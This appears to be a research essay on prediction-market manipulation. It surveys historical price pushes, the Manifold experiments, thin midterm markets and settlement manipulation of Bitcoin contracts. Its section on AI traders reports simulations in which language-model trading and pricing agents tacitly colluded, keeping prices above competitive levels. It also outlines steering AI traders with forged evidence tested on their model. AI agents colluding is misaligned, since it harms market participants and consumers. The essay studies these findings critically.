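Iowa listed one kind of contract that paid out if a candidate won the most votes and another that paid according to the candidate's share of the vote, which let Rhode and Strumpf check what other traders believed. If other traders had thought the buyer knew something, they should have moved both prices. When the economist traded only one kind, the price of the other barely moved. When the economist traded both, as a real insider probably would, the price was still about 2 percent off after twelve hours and took about a day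 to return. The effects of trades in the second half of the experiment also took about a day to wear off, even though the market had grown by then. With so few trades, these differences could be due to chance.

### Accusations in New York and attacks in 2004

Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the last month of a campaign. In 1916 people wagered $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund for betting. Critics accused its supporters of bluffing, which meant offering a bet at flattering odds and withdrawing it when someone accepted.

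Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of manipulation in the newspapers of the time. Twenty-seven concerned bluffs or sham bets between friends, which had little or no effect on prices. The other 19 concerned real bets. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 cents on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. The Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents over two days around alleged Democratic attacks and then fell back sharply.

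The effects seem to have lasted longer in state and city races. When Rhode and Strumpf included those races, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic attack. Half of the alleged attacks came in the last four days or so of a campaign, so a distortion this long could have lasted until the vote. But nobody proved the accusations, and real news may have caused some of the price changes.

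The attacks of 2004 are better documented. TradeSports, an exchange in Dublin, ran the most influential market on that year's US presidential election, with more than $15 million in trading. On 13 September the price of a Bush victory fell by 13 points in 14 minutes. On 15 October it fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes, and the exchange confirmed that a single investor was responsible. After the selling stopped, the price took about 45 minutes to return to its normal range in September and three minutes in October.

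The October seller put up only about $20,000. Buying the contracts back immediately would have lost a little over a tenth of that, and holding them until Bush won would have lost all of it. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the episode, and Rhode and Strumpf note that a full-page advertisement in the paper would have cost $200,000. If the seller wanted publicity, three minutes was long enough to get it. TradeSports complained of "rogue traders" who wanted to drive Bush's price down, but the trading data contain no names and do not show what the seller wanted.

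### A price that stayed put for hours

On 23 October 2012 a large order on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports, raised Mitt Romney's price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49. The price quickly fell back. According to *When Predictions Become News*, nobody has confirmed who placed the order.

Intrade's records show a much longer effort, though not whether the same person was behind both. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in the exchange's 2012 presidential market, using data that identified traders by account number instead of name. One trader bet only on Romney and against Obama, built up the position over months, and lost $6.9 million. This trader supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and about a third in the last two weeks.

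On the afternoon of Election Day 2012, Intrade's order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 percent of their face value, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 percent. In the early evening, raising Obama's price above 71 percent would have taken more than $100,000, and traders had no quick way to send new money to the exchange.

The trader spent more than $375,000 to hold Intrade's prices steady for 90 minutes from 7:30 pm. On Betfair, a larger exchange with nearly identical contracts, Obama's price rose as results came in, but on Intrade it hardly moved. At about 9 pm the trader stopped, and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level. An hour later the trader returned and a gap opened again.

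Betfair's price is the best available estimate of what Intrade's price would have been without this trader. Obama had traded 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade for months. People could have bet on Obama at Intrade and against him at Betfair for a nearly certain profit, but they would have needed cash on both exchanges, some of it converted into pounds. Shleifer and Vishny's point that arbitrage takes capital applied even in one of the most closely watched markets in the world.

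Distorting the price accounted for only part of the trader's $6.9 million loss. The trader bought or sold about 2.1 million contracts, each with a face value of $10. If Betfair's prices were right, the trader gave up between 50 cents and $1 on each contract, or roughly $1 million to $2 million in total, and lost the rest because the bet turned out wrong.

Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that the trader wanted to help Romney's fundraising, morale or turnout than that the trader believed in his chances or wanted insurance against stock market losses. A trader who simply believed in Romney's chances could have bet on him more cheaply on Betfair, but they cannot rule this motive out because Betfair was harder to use from the United States. Insurance would have worked only if share prices rose when Romney's chances did, and during the first debate they fell slightly as Obama's price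 dropped.

### Manipulator or large bettor?

Written evidence of a manipulator's intent is rare. *When Predictions Become News* quotes an email from before the 1999 state election in Berlin, in which the local headquarters of the Free Democrats asked members to buy the party's contracts. The newspaper *Tagesspiegel* was publishing the prices every day, and the party stood at 4.23 percent of the vote. The headquarters explained that the price needed to rise because many citizens took the market for an opinion poll. The motive is clear, but the email is not evidence that members bought anything or that the price moved. The headquarters also expressed confidence in the party's success, so some members may have bought because they thought the contracts were cheap.

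In 2024 people had to judge a much larger bettor without such an email. By mid-October, many people distrusted the motives of one of the largest holders of Donald Trump contracts on Polymarket, where Trump's lead was much larger than in the polls (CoinDesk, 2024). At the end of the month, Polymarket put his chance of winning at 67 percent. *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that researchers had also found many wash trades, in which people in effect trade with themselves. Some observers suspected an influence campaign, but the experts interviewed for CoinDesk's *U.S. Election Betting* (2024) saw little or no evidence of one.

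The bettor turned out to be a French investor who apparently wanted to make money. The best evidence for this is that the investor commissioned private polls, which someone who only wanted to move the price would not have needed. Trump's victory made the bets profitable, but a manipulator who bet on Trump would have profited too.

A bettor's trading style can also be a clue to their motive. Someone who wants a profit looks for the best price and tries not to disturb it. The TradeSports seller pushed the price down by 44 points in three minutes, and the Intrade trader kept buying Romney contracts where they were expensive. Neither pattern proves that the trader wasn't seeking a profit, since a trader may be in a hurry or have another bet that depends on the price. Polymarket users alleged such a side bet in September 2024, as described in Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds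 for a side bet?*.

The French investor's purchases probably raised Trump's price, whatever the motive behind them. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024) cites analysts who thought the market lacked liquidity, and reports that one bettor's order had moved the price sharply against that bettor. No one can say how much of Trump's 67 percent was due to the investor, because other traders were reacting to campaign news at the same time.

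Exchanges and regulators have the same difficulty with motives. They could wait for losing traders to complain, but Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) warns that this would produce many false alarms, since those traders may wrongly claim that the event was rigged.

In August 2026, before the US midterm elections in November, Polymarket said it had referred more than 100 cases to law enforcement, according to *Polymarket Puts Surveillance Controls on Display before US Midterms* (Chepkova, 2026). By late October it had investigated dozens of election-related cases, according to WEMU's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Kalshi fined a congressional candidate in North Carolina and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race. The rule against this applies whether a candidate trades to profit from what she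 knows or to make her campaign look stronger.

After the election, the *New York Times* raised questions about whether a Polymarket trader who had won bets on Senate races had inside knowledge. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, looked at the trader's wider history and found other possible explanations. The trader was not suspected of trying to mislead anyone. None of these reports establishes that someone pushed a midterm price to influence voters.

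### Fake polls and a nine-second price change

A manipulator can also try to move a price with false news. In August 2026 a company called Median Strategies released three invented polls. One showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, leading her challenger Nithya Raman by double digits, and Bass promoted it. *Fake Poll Scandal Has All the Earmarks of a Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Dayen, 2026) argued that this was exactly how someone would rig a political prediction market. A trader could buy contracts, publish the poll, and sell when the price rose.

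So far nobody has found such trades. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, an NPR report, identifies the person behind the polls as a 21-year-old who called them a social experiment and denied placing any bets. People with knowledge of his Kalshi account said he had not bet on the races there. Polymarket found no account in his name, but its overseas platform lets people trade anonymously.

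Kalshi said its markets "barely reacted" to the polls, and called the markets a filter for misinformation. Even if that is right, a poll from an unknown company is easy to ignore, and traders do rely on polls they trust. Before Wisconsin's primary for governor, polls showed David Crowley far behind and Kalshi's market also gave him little chance, but he won. A false poll under a respected firm's name would be a much harder test.

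Kalshi also told NPR about its own study of a market on the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June. A trader had bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, and Kalshi said the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has a commercial interest in this claim because it promotes its prices as reliable forecasts, and nobody seems to have checked the claim independently. To verify it, an outside researcher would need to know when the trader placed each order, how far the price moved, and what the same contract cost on Polymarket at the time. Nine seconds is hardly enough time for people to weigh evidence, so if the figure is right, the correction probably came from trading programs and orders already waiting.

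It is also unclear whether the price returned to a good estimate. Just before the primary, Pratt's price on Kalshi implied a 78 percent chance of reaching the run-off. During the count his price fell from 82 percent to 23, and he finished third. Events with a 22 percent chance happen fairly often, so this one result doesn't prove the estimate was wrong.

Influencers then cited the fall in Pratt's price as a sign that officials were rigging the count. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that the exchanges had sponsored some of these posts.

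### Attacks that nobody noticed

The table compares the cases in which someone traded, or allegedly traded, to move a price.

| Case | Money | Price change | Time to reversal | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York presidential betting, 1880–1944 | Unknown | 2 to 12 cents | 1 to 2 days | Newspaper accusations |
| Iowa, 2000 | $3,116 in 11 rounds | 4 percent on average | Up to 12 hours on average | Planned experiment |
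| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | About $20,000 | 54 to 10 | 3 minutes after selling stopped | Rapid selling by one investor |
| Intrade, 23 October 2012 | Unknown | 41 to 49 cents | Quick, exact time unknown | None beyond the order itself |
| Intrade, Election Day 2012 | Over $375,000 in 90 minutes | Kept Obama near 70 while Betfair rose | Immediate, once the trader stopped | Bought at worse prices than Betfair's |
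| Los Angeles primary, 2026 | Over $1 million | Not published | 9 seconds, according to Kalshi | None published |

Most of these prices recovered quickly, but this is weak evidence of how often manipulation fails. People notice when a price jumps and falls back. If a manipulator raised a price slowly and it stayed up, everyone else would probably think that opinion had changed. Rothschild and Sethi could trace the Intrade trader's purchases only because the exchange gave them data on every account.

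The New York odds allow a rough test for unreported manipulation. Most accusers claimed that a party had inflated the favourite's price. If this had worked regularly, favourites would have won less often than their odds implied. Rhode and Strumpf found that they won more often, and candidates priced above 70 cents almost always won. Partisans therefore do not seem to have inflated favourites' prices in general, though this does not rule out successful manipulation in particular races.

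A quick reversal doesn't prove that traders recognised an attack either. Solimano, writing for DL News, describes a study of the 2024 election, which found that 58 percent of Polymarket's national presidential markets tended to reverse one day's price change on the next. If prices often reverse anyway, some will fall back after a suspicious purchase whether or not anyone tried to correct them. The study also found that Polymarket's daily price changes barely matched those on Kalshi or PredictIt, so another exchange's price will not always be as useful a comparison as Betfair's was in 2012.

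Most of the documented cases also come from presidential elections, which attract far more traders than other questions. In 2024 Kalshi offered markets on only 9 percent of congressional races. By August 2026 people had bet on 460 of the 470 seats up for election, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). The group's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1 percent of accounts held 68 percent of the midterm betting on Polymarket. It counted $133 million in bets on the November races and examined 7,466 markets, which works out at roughly $18,000 per market, less than the TradeSports seller used in three minutes.

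## Why do distortions last in thinly traded markets?

Many markets have only a few dozen traders with little money, and on many days nobody trades. The best evidence on how such markets respond to manipulation comes from Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold. They moved prices by five percentage points and could still detect the effect two months later.

### Sixty days on Manifold

The markets in the experiment were small, with an average of 27 traders, but the researchers left out any with fewer than 10. They also left out any market where pushing the price would have cost more than 200 units of mana, Manifold's own currency, then worth $2 in total. About one in eight of the markets they used was about artificial intelligence.

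The researchers mainly compared markets they had pushed up with markets they had pushed down. The gap between these groups starts at about 10 points, so it is easier to detect than the five-point gap between either group and the markets they left alone.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

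Correction seems to speed up again in the second month, but this may be due to chance. The researchers recorded only one price per market at 60 days, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 8 points. By then 46 of the markets had resolved, which moves the price to about 0 or 100 regardless of earlier trading. Without those markets, the gap was 5.9 points and the reversion was 41 percent.

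### Why traders stop partway

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected prices to recover further than they did, but their model shows why recovery can stop early even when every trader is paying attention. As described earlier, a program sells contracts and keeps the product of its yes and no holdings constant. In the basic version, the program starts with 1,000 contracts of each kind. There are 11 risk-averse traders with 100 units of money each, and their probability estimates run from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Their trades leave the price at 50 cents.

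A manipulator then raises the price to 55 cents by spending about 106 units on 201 yes contracts, and keeps the contracts. In each later round, one randomly chosen trader adjusts their bets. After 100 rounds the price has fallen only to about 53 cents, so the reversion is 40 percent.

For the price to return to 50 cents, the traders would together have to hold 201 more contracts against the event than before. At 50 cents they don't want to, because they already hold the bets they think are worth the risk. They will take on more risk only if the price stays above 50 cents and so offers them a better deal. For small pushes near 50 cents, the model implies that approximately

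reversion = *E*/(*E* + *L*)

where *L* is the number of contracts of each kind that the program holds, and *E* is the traders' money after multiplying each trader's share by 4*π*(1 − *π*), with *π* for that trader's belief. The money of someone who thinks the probability is 50 percent counts in full. The money of someone who is certain counts for nothing, because they have already bet all of it and see no reason to change sides. The 11 traders have 1,100 units in total, but *E* is only 660, and 660/1,660 is 40 percent.

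The table shows what happened in the simulations when Rasooly and Rozzi changed one assumption at a time.

| Traders | Their beliefs | Weight they give the market price | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 to 100% | None | 40% |
| 61 | 0 to 100% | None | 82% |
| 11 | All 50% | None | 52% |
| 11 | 0 to 100% | 60% | 26% |
| 11 | 0 to 100% | 100% | 0% |

More traders bring more money to bet against the manipulator. Agreement among traders also helps correct the price, because none of them has already spent all their money on an extreme view. Distortions are harder to correct when traders learn from the price, as the herding traders did in the simulations with a whale.

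The formula also shows the limits of having a sponsor pay for depth. If the program held 10,000 contracts of each kind, the same push would cost ten times as much, but the 11 traders would undo only about 6 percent of it.

In the real Manifold markets, the reward for correcting a price was tiny. If the correct price was 50 cents, undoing even a 200-mana push away from it would have earned a trader about 10 mana on average, or 10 cents.

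### Which markets resisted

The model suggests that a market should recover faster if it has more traders, or if its traders have a source of information besides the price. Some Manifold questions also appear on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of betting. A trader who can look up the Metaculus estimate has less need to learn from Manifold's price.

Rasooly and Rozzi compared how far prices had reverted after a week in markets with different characteristics. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference in reversion at least as large as the one observed if the characteristic had no effect.

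| Characteristic | Reversion with it | Reversion without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, and the researchers planned the comparisons in advance. But none of the *p*-values is low enough to be convincing after five tests, and the tests overlap, since a market with many traders usually also has many comments. Only 9 percent of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus. The researchers also couldn't assign these characteristics at random, so questions on Metaculus may recover faster just because they are well known.

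The result for recent trading is the strongest, and it suggests that distortions last because few people are trading to correct them. Of the 556 markets that the researchers manipulated, only about 104 had any trading in the previous day, according to the plan that Rasooly and Rozzi registered for their next experiment. In the others, a false price might last for days before anyone responded to it.

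Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63 percent of the distortion remained after a week.

### Real money and larger pushes

Traders seem to have had a reason to correct the price even though they couldn't turn mana into cash, because they could donate their winnings to charity. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation value of mana to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week. Manifold's prices were also well calibrated, which means that events priced at 40 percent happened about 40 percent of the time.

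Rasooly and Rozzi later ran their test with real money, when Manifold opened markets in a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they pushed the price in 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of about $16. They chose four points instead of the earlier five because their first paper was already circulating and traders might have recognised the pattern.

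The gap between the two groups shrank from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a reversion of 42 percent. This was faster than in the main experiment, but the dollar markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, reversion was 43 percent with dollars and 51 percent with mana. There is therefore no sign that real money by itself makes markets correct faster. However, a sizeable difference could have gone undetected with only 110 markets, and traders could expect to earn only about 60 cents by correcting a $16 push at 50 cents.

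The size of the push may matter more than the currency. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted partly because a change of five points looks plausible. A much larger change might not persuade anyone, and it would be far more profitable to correct. They expect pushes of intermediate size to have the most lasting effect, but they did not test this. The attack on TradeSports in October 2004 fits this idea, since it moved the price by 44 points and the effect disappeared within minutes. The trades at the Iowa Electronic Markets moved prices by only 4 percent, and their effect still disappeared within about 12 hours, so a small push doesn't necessarily last if enough people are watching.

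In some ways the experiment probably understates the danger of manipulation. The researchers traded only once in each market, while a real manipulator could trade again whenever the price recovered. They also left out markets with fewer than 10 traders and markets on events in the distant future, both of which are probably easier to manipulate.

The implications for large markets are less clear. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that moving the price by the same amount costs more in a large market, so traders with limited money would find the move harder to undo, and they might also take an expensive bet as a sign of real information. But large markets have more traders with more money, and no one has run the experiment there. Most large exchanges use order books, where the quoted price can recover without a corrective bet. After a manipulator buys up the cheap offers, other traders can post new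 ones at the old price. On Manifold, the price recovers only if someone trades against the program.

### How common thin markets are

Most markets on the big exchanges are small. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and March 2026. The average total trading volume per market was $108,866, but the median was only $5,817. These figures are probably too high, because they include wash trades. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports that researchers at Columbia University attributed about a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years to wash trades.

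The group's August 2026 study of 7,466 markets on US congressional races shows how this happens. Exchanges had opened 16 times as many congressional markets as in 2024, but the money bet had grown by less than half. Only 55 percent of the markets were on who would win a race, down from 92 percent in 2024. The rest were on narrower questions such as turnout, winning margins and endorsements. On Kalshi, 95 percent of the betting was on 50 of the 470 seats.

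The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's most quoted figure is that 87 percent of the markets in its study are thin, but the group defines "thin" in different ways. In its briefing, it reported that 87 percent had a volume below $10,000. In its press release, it used the same figure for a broader category that also includes larger markets with very few traders. The briefing puts that broader category at 80 percent, but it can't be smaller than the narrower one if both figures describe the same markets. The 80 percent may refer only to Polymarket, the one exchange for which the group could count accounts. On any of these definitions, at least four out of five markets were thin.

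Volume is also a poor measure of how easily a price moves, because it counts past bets and not the orders now waiting in the order book. According to the briefing, $100 was enough to move the price by five cents or more in 69 percent of the markets under $10,000 that had an order book at the time. Five cents is also how far Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices on Manifold.

The data are from 10 August, almost three months before the election. In 2024 only 8 percent of the eventual betting had taken place by the same point, so many of these markets probably became deeper later. The group, a self-described research and advocacy organisation, argues that election betting threatens democracy, so it has a reason to choose alarming figures. It also treats concentration as a danger in itself, noting that the ten largest Polymarket accounts had bet on 91 percent of the seats. Those accounts could be manipulators,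 but a few professional traders correcting prices across hundreds of small markets would produce the same pattern.

### Can AI traders watch the small markets?

Suppose someone spends $100 to move the price in a thinly traded market from 50 cents to 55. If 50 cents was right, a trader who brings the price back can expect to earn about $5, provided there are enough orders to trade against. Few people would study a local election for $5. According to the Pew Research Center, the median Polymarket user made 46 trades over six weeks in the spring of 2026, with an average value of $6.50. Hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). If an AI system could answer the same question for a few cents, correcting the price for $5 might be worthwhile.

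AI systems are now good enough at forecasting to make this plausible. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledged the same problem. A newer comparison that avoids this problem, Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs in a Metaculus tournament.

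However, a trader has to be more accurate than a price to make money by correcting it, and matching good human forecasters may not be enough. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems. The forecasters had seen a recent market price for each question, but 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate, although the leading AI system and the superforecasters came close.

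Many of the AI systems also seem to depend on the market price. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. These models have fewer tools than the best systems, so they are weak evidence of how well the best systems forecast without the price. But an AI trader that relies on the price resembles the traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's model who learn from it. If a manipulator pushes the price up, the AI trader's forecast will probably rise too.

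An AI trader might not need to forecast the event from scratch to correct a distorted price. It could compare today's price with yesterday's, search for news that would explain the change, and bet against the change if it found none. Programs looking for mispriced contracts already did a large share of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, and the distortions still lasted for weeks. However, the experiment took place in 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, and those programs could earn only a few cents from correcting the prices.

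Bots are now common on the larger exchanges. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that bots make up 5 percent of Polymarket accounts and 75 percent of trading volume. But many of them trade in busy markets that settle within minutes or hours. The website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts the bots' share at 45 percent in hourly markets and 31 percent in daily and weekly ones, though the origin of these figures is uncertain. Bots that trade in busy, fast-settling markets may never monitor a thinly traded one, such as a market on turnout in a House race.

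Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports one founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If such profits are common, more AI traders will arrive, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it. Evidence on specialised questions is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well markets of AI traders, of people, and of both together predicted whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. People did best in some fields and worse than the AI traders in others.

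### When AI traders make the same mistakes

A thousand AI traders add little protection if they all make the same mistake. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by

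*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

With *r* at 0.77, averaging three models reduces the squared error by only 15 percent, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than 23 percent. With *r* at 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters according to Spiro, averaging three people's forecasts reduces it by 53 percent.

The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how similar the models' judgments are. Spiro measured each error against what happened, so a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Judging by the human crowd's accuracy on these questions, models with completely independent judgments could still have shown a correlation of about 0.5. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o, and could not search for news.

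Later studies have found similar patterns, though. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest models made closely correlated forecasts, and the third most accurate model helped the group most because its forecasts differed from the rest. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 300 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors. Better AI traders may therefore be less independent of one another.

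A manipulator can exploit an error that traders share by pushing the price in the same direction as the error. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. Suppose the true probability that the insurance agent fails its audit is 30 percent, but most AI traders estimate it at 40. They would not resist a rival firm that pushed the price up to 40 cents, and they might push it there themselves. The rival could also test a forged error log on the model the traders use, and publish it only if the model classified it as genuine. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that a market that copes well with random traders may not cope with traders whose errors are correlated.

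AI traders could also correct prices too little. If two informed traders compete in Kyle's model, they move the price on average two thirds of the way to the true value. If they acted as a cartel, each would trade less and earn an eighth more, and the price would move only halfway. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put AI traders in this market and tested whether such restraint was deliberate. They made copies of a running market, forced one trader in each copy to trade more aggressively, and checked whether the other trader punished it.

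Simple learning programs ended up 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel, but they did not punish a trader who broke this pattern, and breaking it was profitable. Most of the language models that traded cautiously also followed fixed rules and did not respond to their rivals. A more aggressive trader could therefore enter such a market and profit from correcting the price, which a real cartel would try to prevent.

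Studies of AI systems that set prices for goods have produced mixed evidence on whether differences between the systems reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level, but only 7 percent above it when they had different data. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pairing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found few studies of AI agents trading with one another in a live market.

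Tran and Yu found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, hardly adjusted its orders to the market's depth. It traded too little in a deep market and more than twice the competitive amount in a thin one, which pushed the thin market's price about 50 percent too far on average. GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive amount in both.

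## What if the manipulator can change how the bet is settled?

A trader who bets against a false price expects settlement to prove the price wrong. If the manipulator can change the event or how it is measured, the trader may lose despite judging the original odds correctly.

The rival firm spends $560 on 1,253 failure contracts, which raises the price from 30 cents to 60 (in an LMSR market with *b* = 1,000). If the true probability of failure is 30 percent, the firm expects to lose $184. But if it has also bribed someone at the auditor, raising the chance of a recorded failure to 90 percent, its contracts are worth $1,128 on average and it expects to make $568, less the bribe. A trader who doesn't know about the bribe and brings the price back to 30 cents expects to gain $184 but will lose $568 on average. Anyone who does know will also buy failure contracts, until the price reaches 90 cents.

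A price of 90 cents is accurate because the contract will pay out 90 percent of the time, so nobody can expect to profit by betting against it. Depth no longer protects the market. With *b* = 10,000, the rival can place a bet ten times as large before the price reaches 60 cents, and its expected profit before subtracting the bribe rises to about $5,680.

### Moving one price to win a bet on it

The manipulator doesn't need to bribe anyone if the bet settles on a market price. Zhang (2022), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, describes a cash-settled derivative as a contract whose payoff depends on a price benchmark, which comes from trades in an underlying good. For example, a cash-settled wheat future pays according to the price of wheat, without anyone delivering wheat.

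Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed that a trader with no information can profit from such contracts. The trader first buys futures and then, just before settlement, buys the good itself to raise the price on which the futures pay. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the trader holds *F* futures and buys *y* units of the good, each of which raises its price by *λ*. The futures gain *λyF*. After settlement the price falls back, and the trader loses at most *λy* on each unit, or *λy*² in total. The profit is then

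*λy*(*F* − *y*)

which is positive whenever the bet is larger than the push, and largest when *y* is half of *F*. With 10,000 futures and a *λ* of a hundredth of a cent, buying 5,000 units raises the price by 50 cents. The trader gains $5,000 on the futures and loses $2,500 on the good.

This calculation ignores other traders, who may expect the push and allow for it. In Kumar and Seppi's model, the manipulator still makes money on average, but the profit falls to zero as more manipulators compete. Even then, manipulation still affects liquidity. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) discusses a case in which India's securities regulator alleged that someone had manipulated the settlement price of stock futures in September 2012.

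### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026 Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new period begins every five minutes, day and night. Until August, Polymarket took the start and end prices from single readings of Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu studied the first eight weeks of this contract. In the median period, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's price stayed very close to Chainlink's. The median change in Bitcoin's price over five minutes was 0.07 percent, so moving the price slightly at the end could often decide the bet.

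They compared trading on Binance after Polymarket launched short bets of this kind with trading from July to early October 2025, before the launch. After the launch, net order flow (the gap between purchases and sales) in the last ten seconds of a bet was about 50 percent larger relative to the rest of the bet. About a tenth of the final price change reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. A price change caused by news about Bitcoin's value should last longer.

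The launch could have coincided with some other change in trading, but the effects were strongest when a push was most useful. In about 6 percent of periods, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. The final rise in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others, and a quarter of the price change reversed.

To find individual attempts at manipulation, Dai, Jia and Yu divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds of each period by the typical size of ten-second flows earlier in that period. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. This cutoff is a convention, so it doesn't show how common manipulation was, and some of these bursts of orders were probably reactions to news. The measure leaves out the contract's price and outcome, so it can be used to check whether the bursts changed who won.

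| Price of the favoured side, ten seconds before the end | Favourite lost when the burst went against it | Favourite lost in normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The last row covers 304 periods. In another 300 periods, the burst went in the favourite's direction and the favourite nearly always won. Across both groups, favourites priced at 90 cents or more lost about 19 percent of the time. Any large order in the final seconds can move Bitcoin's price, whatever the reason for it, so the table is evidence that the bursts decided bets, but not that anyone intended them to.

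### Who made money, and was it hedging?

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai, Jia and Yu could calculate each account's profit. They classified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators. In the manipulated periods, these accounts gained $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. In other periods, these accounts roughly broke even.

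The $8.2 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because some accounts would pass the test by luck. To qualify, an account had to trade in at least five manipulated periods and make at least $2,000 in them. Accounts that did so by luck would also tend to do no better than average elsewhere. A later check suggests luck explains only part of the total. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, Dai, Jia and Yu applied the same test to periods with unusually large order flow over the whole last minute. Only 184 accounts passed, with a combined profit of $1.1 million, although people were also betting less by then.

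The study also doesn't match Polymarket accounts to traders on Binance. The 821 accounts made an average of $5,096 per manipulated period, while the final burst of trading on Binance averaged $1.7 million. If the same people did both, they made a net profit only if their fees and losses on the Bitcoin were below about 0.3 percent of the burst.

Hedging is the most obvious innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold many contracts on a rise will lose money if Bitcoin rises, and can buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai, Jia and Yu give three reasons to reject this explanation:

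- When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value. There is little to hedge, yet bursts overturned many of these bets.
- Market makers built up their positions steadily over the five minutes, but most of the Bitcoin trading came in the last ten seconds.
- Just before the final burst, the market makers together were short about 1,350 contracts on average, which could cost them at most about $1,350. Nobody needs $1.7 million of Bitcoin to cover that.

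The size of the trades is the most convincing of these arguments, because it also rules out a market maker who waits until the last moment to hedge.

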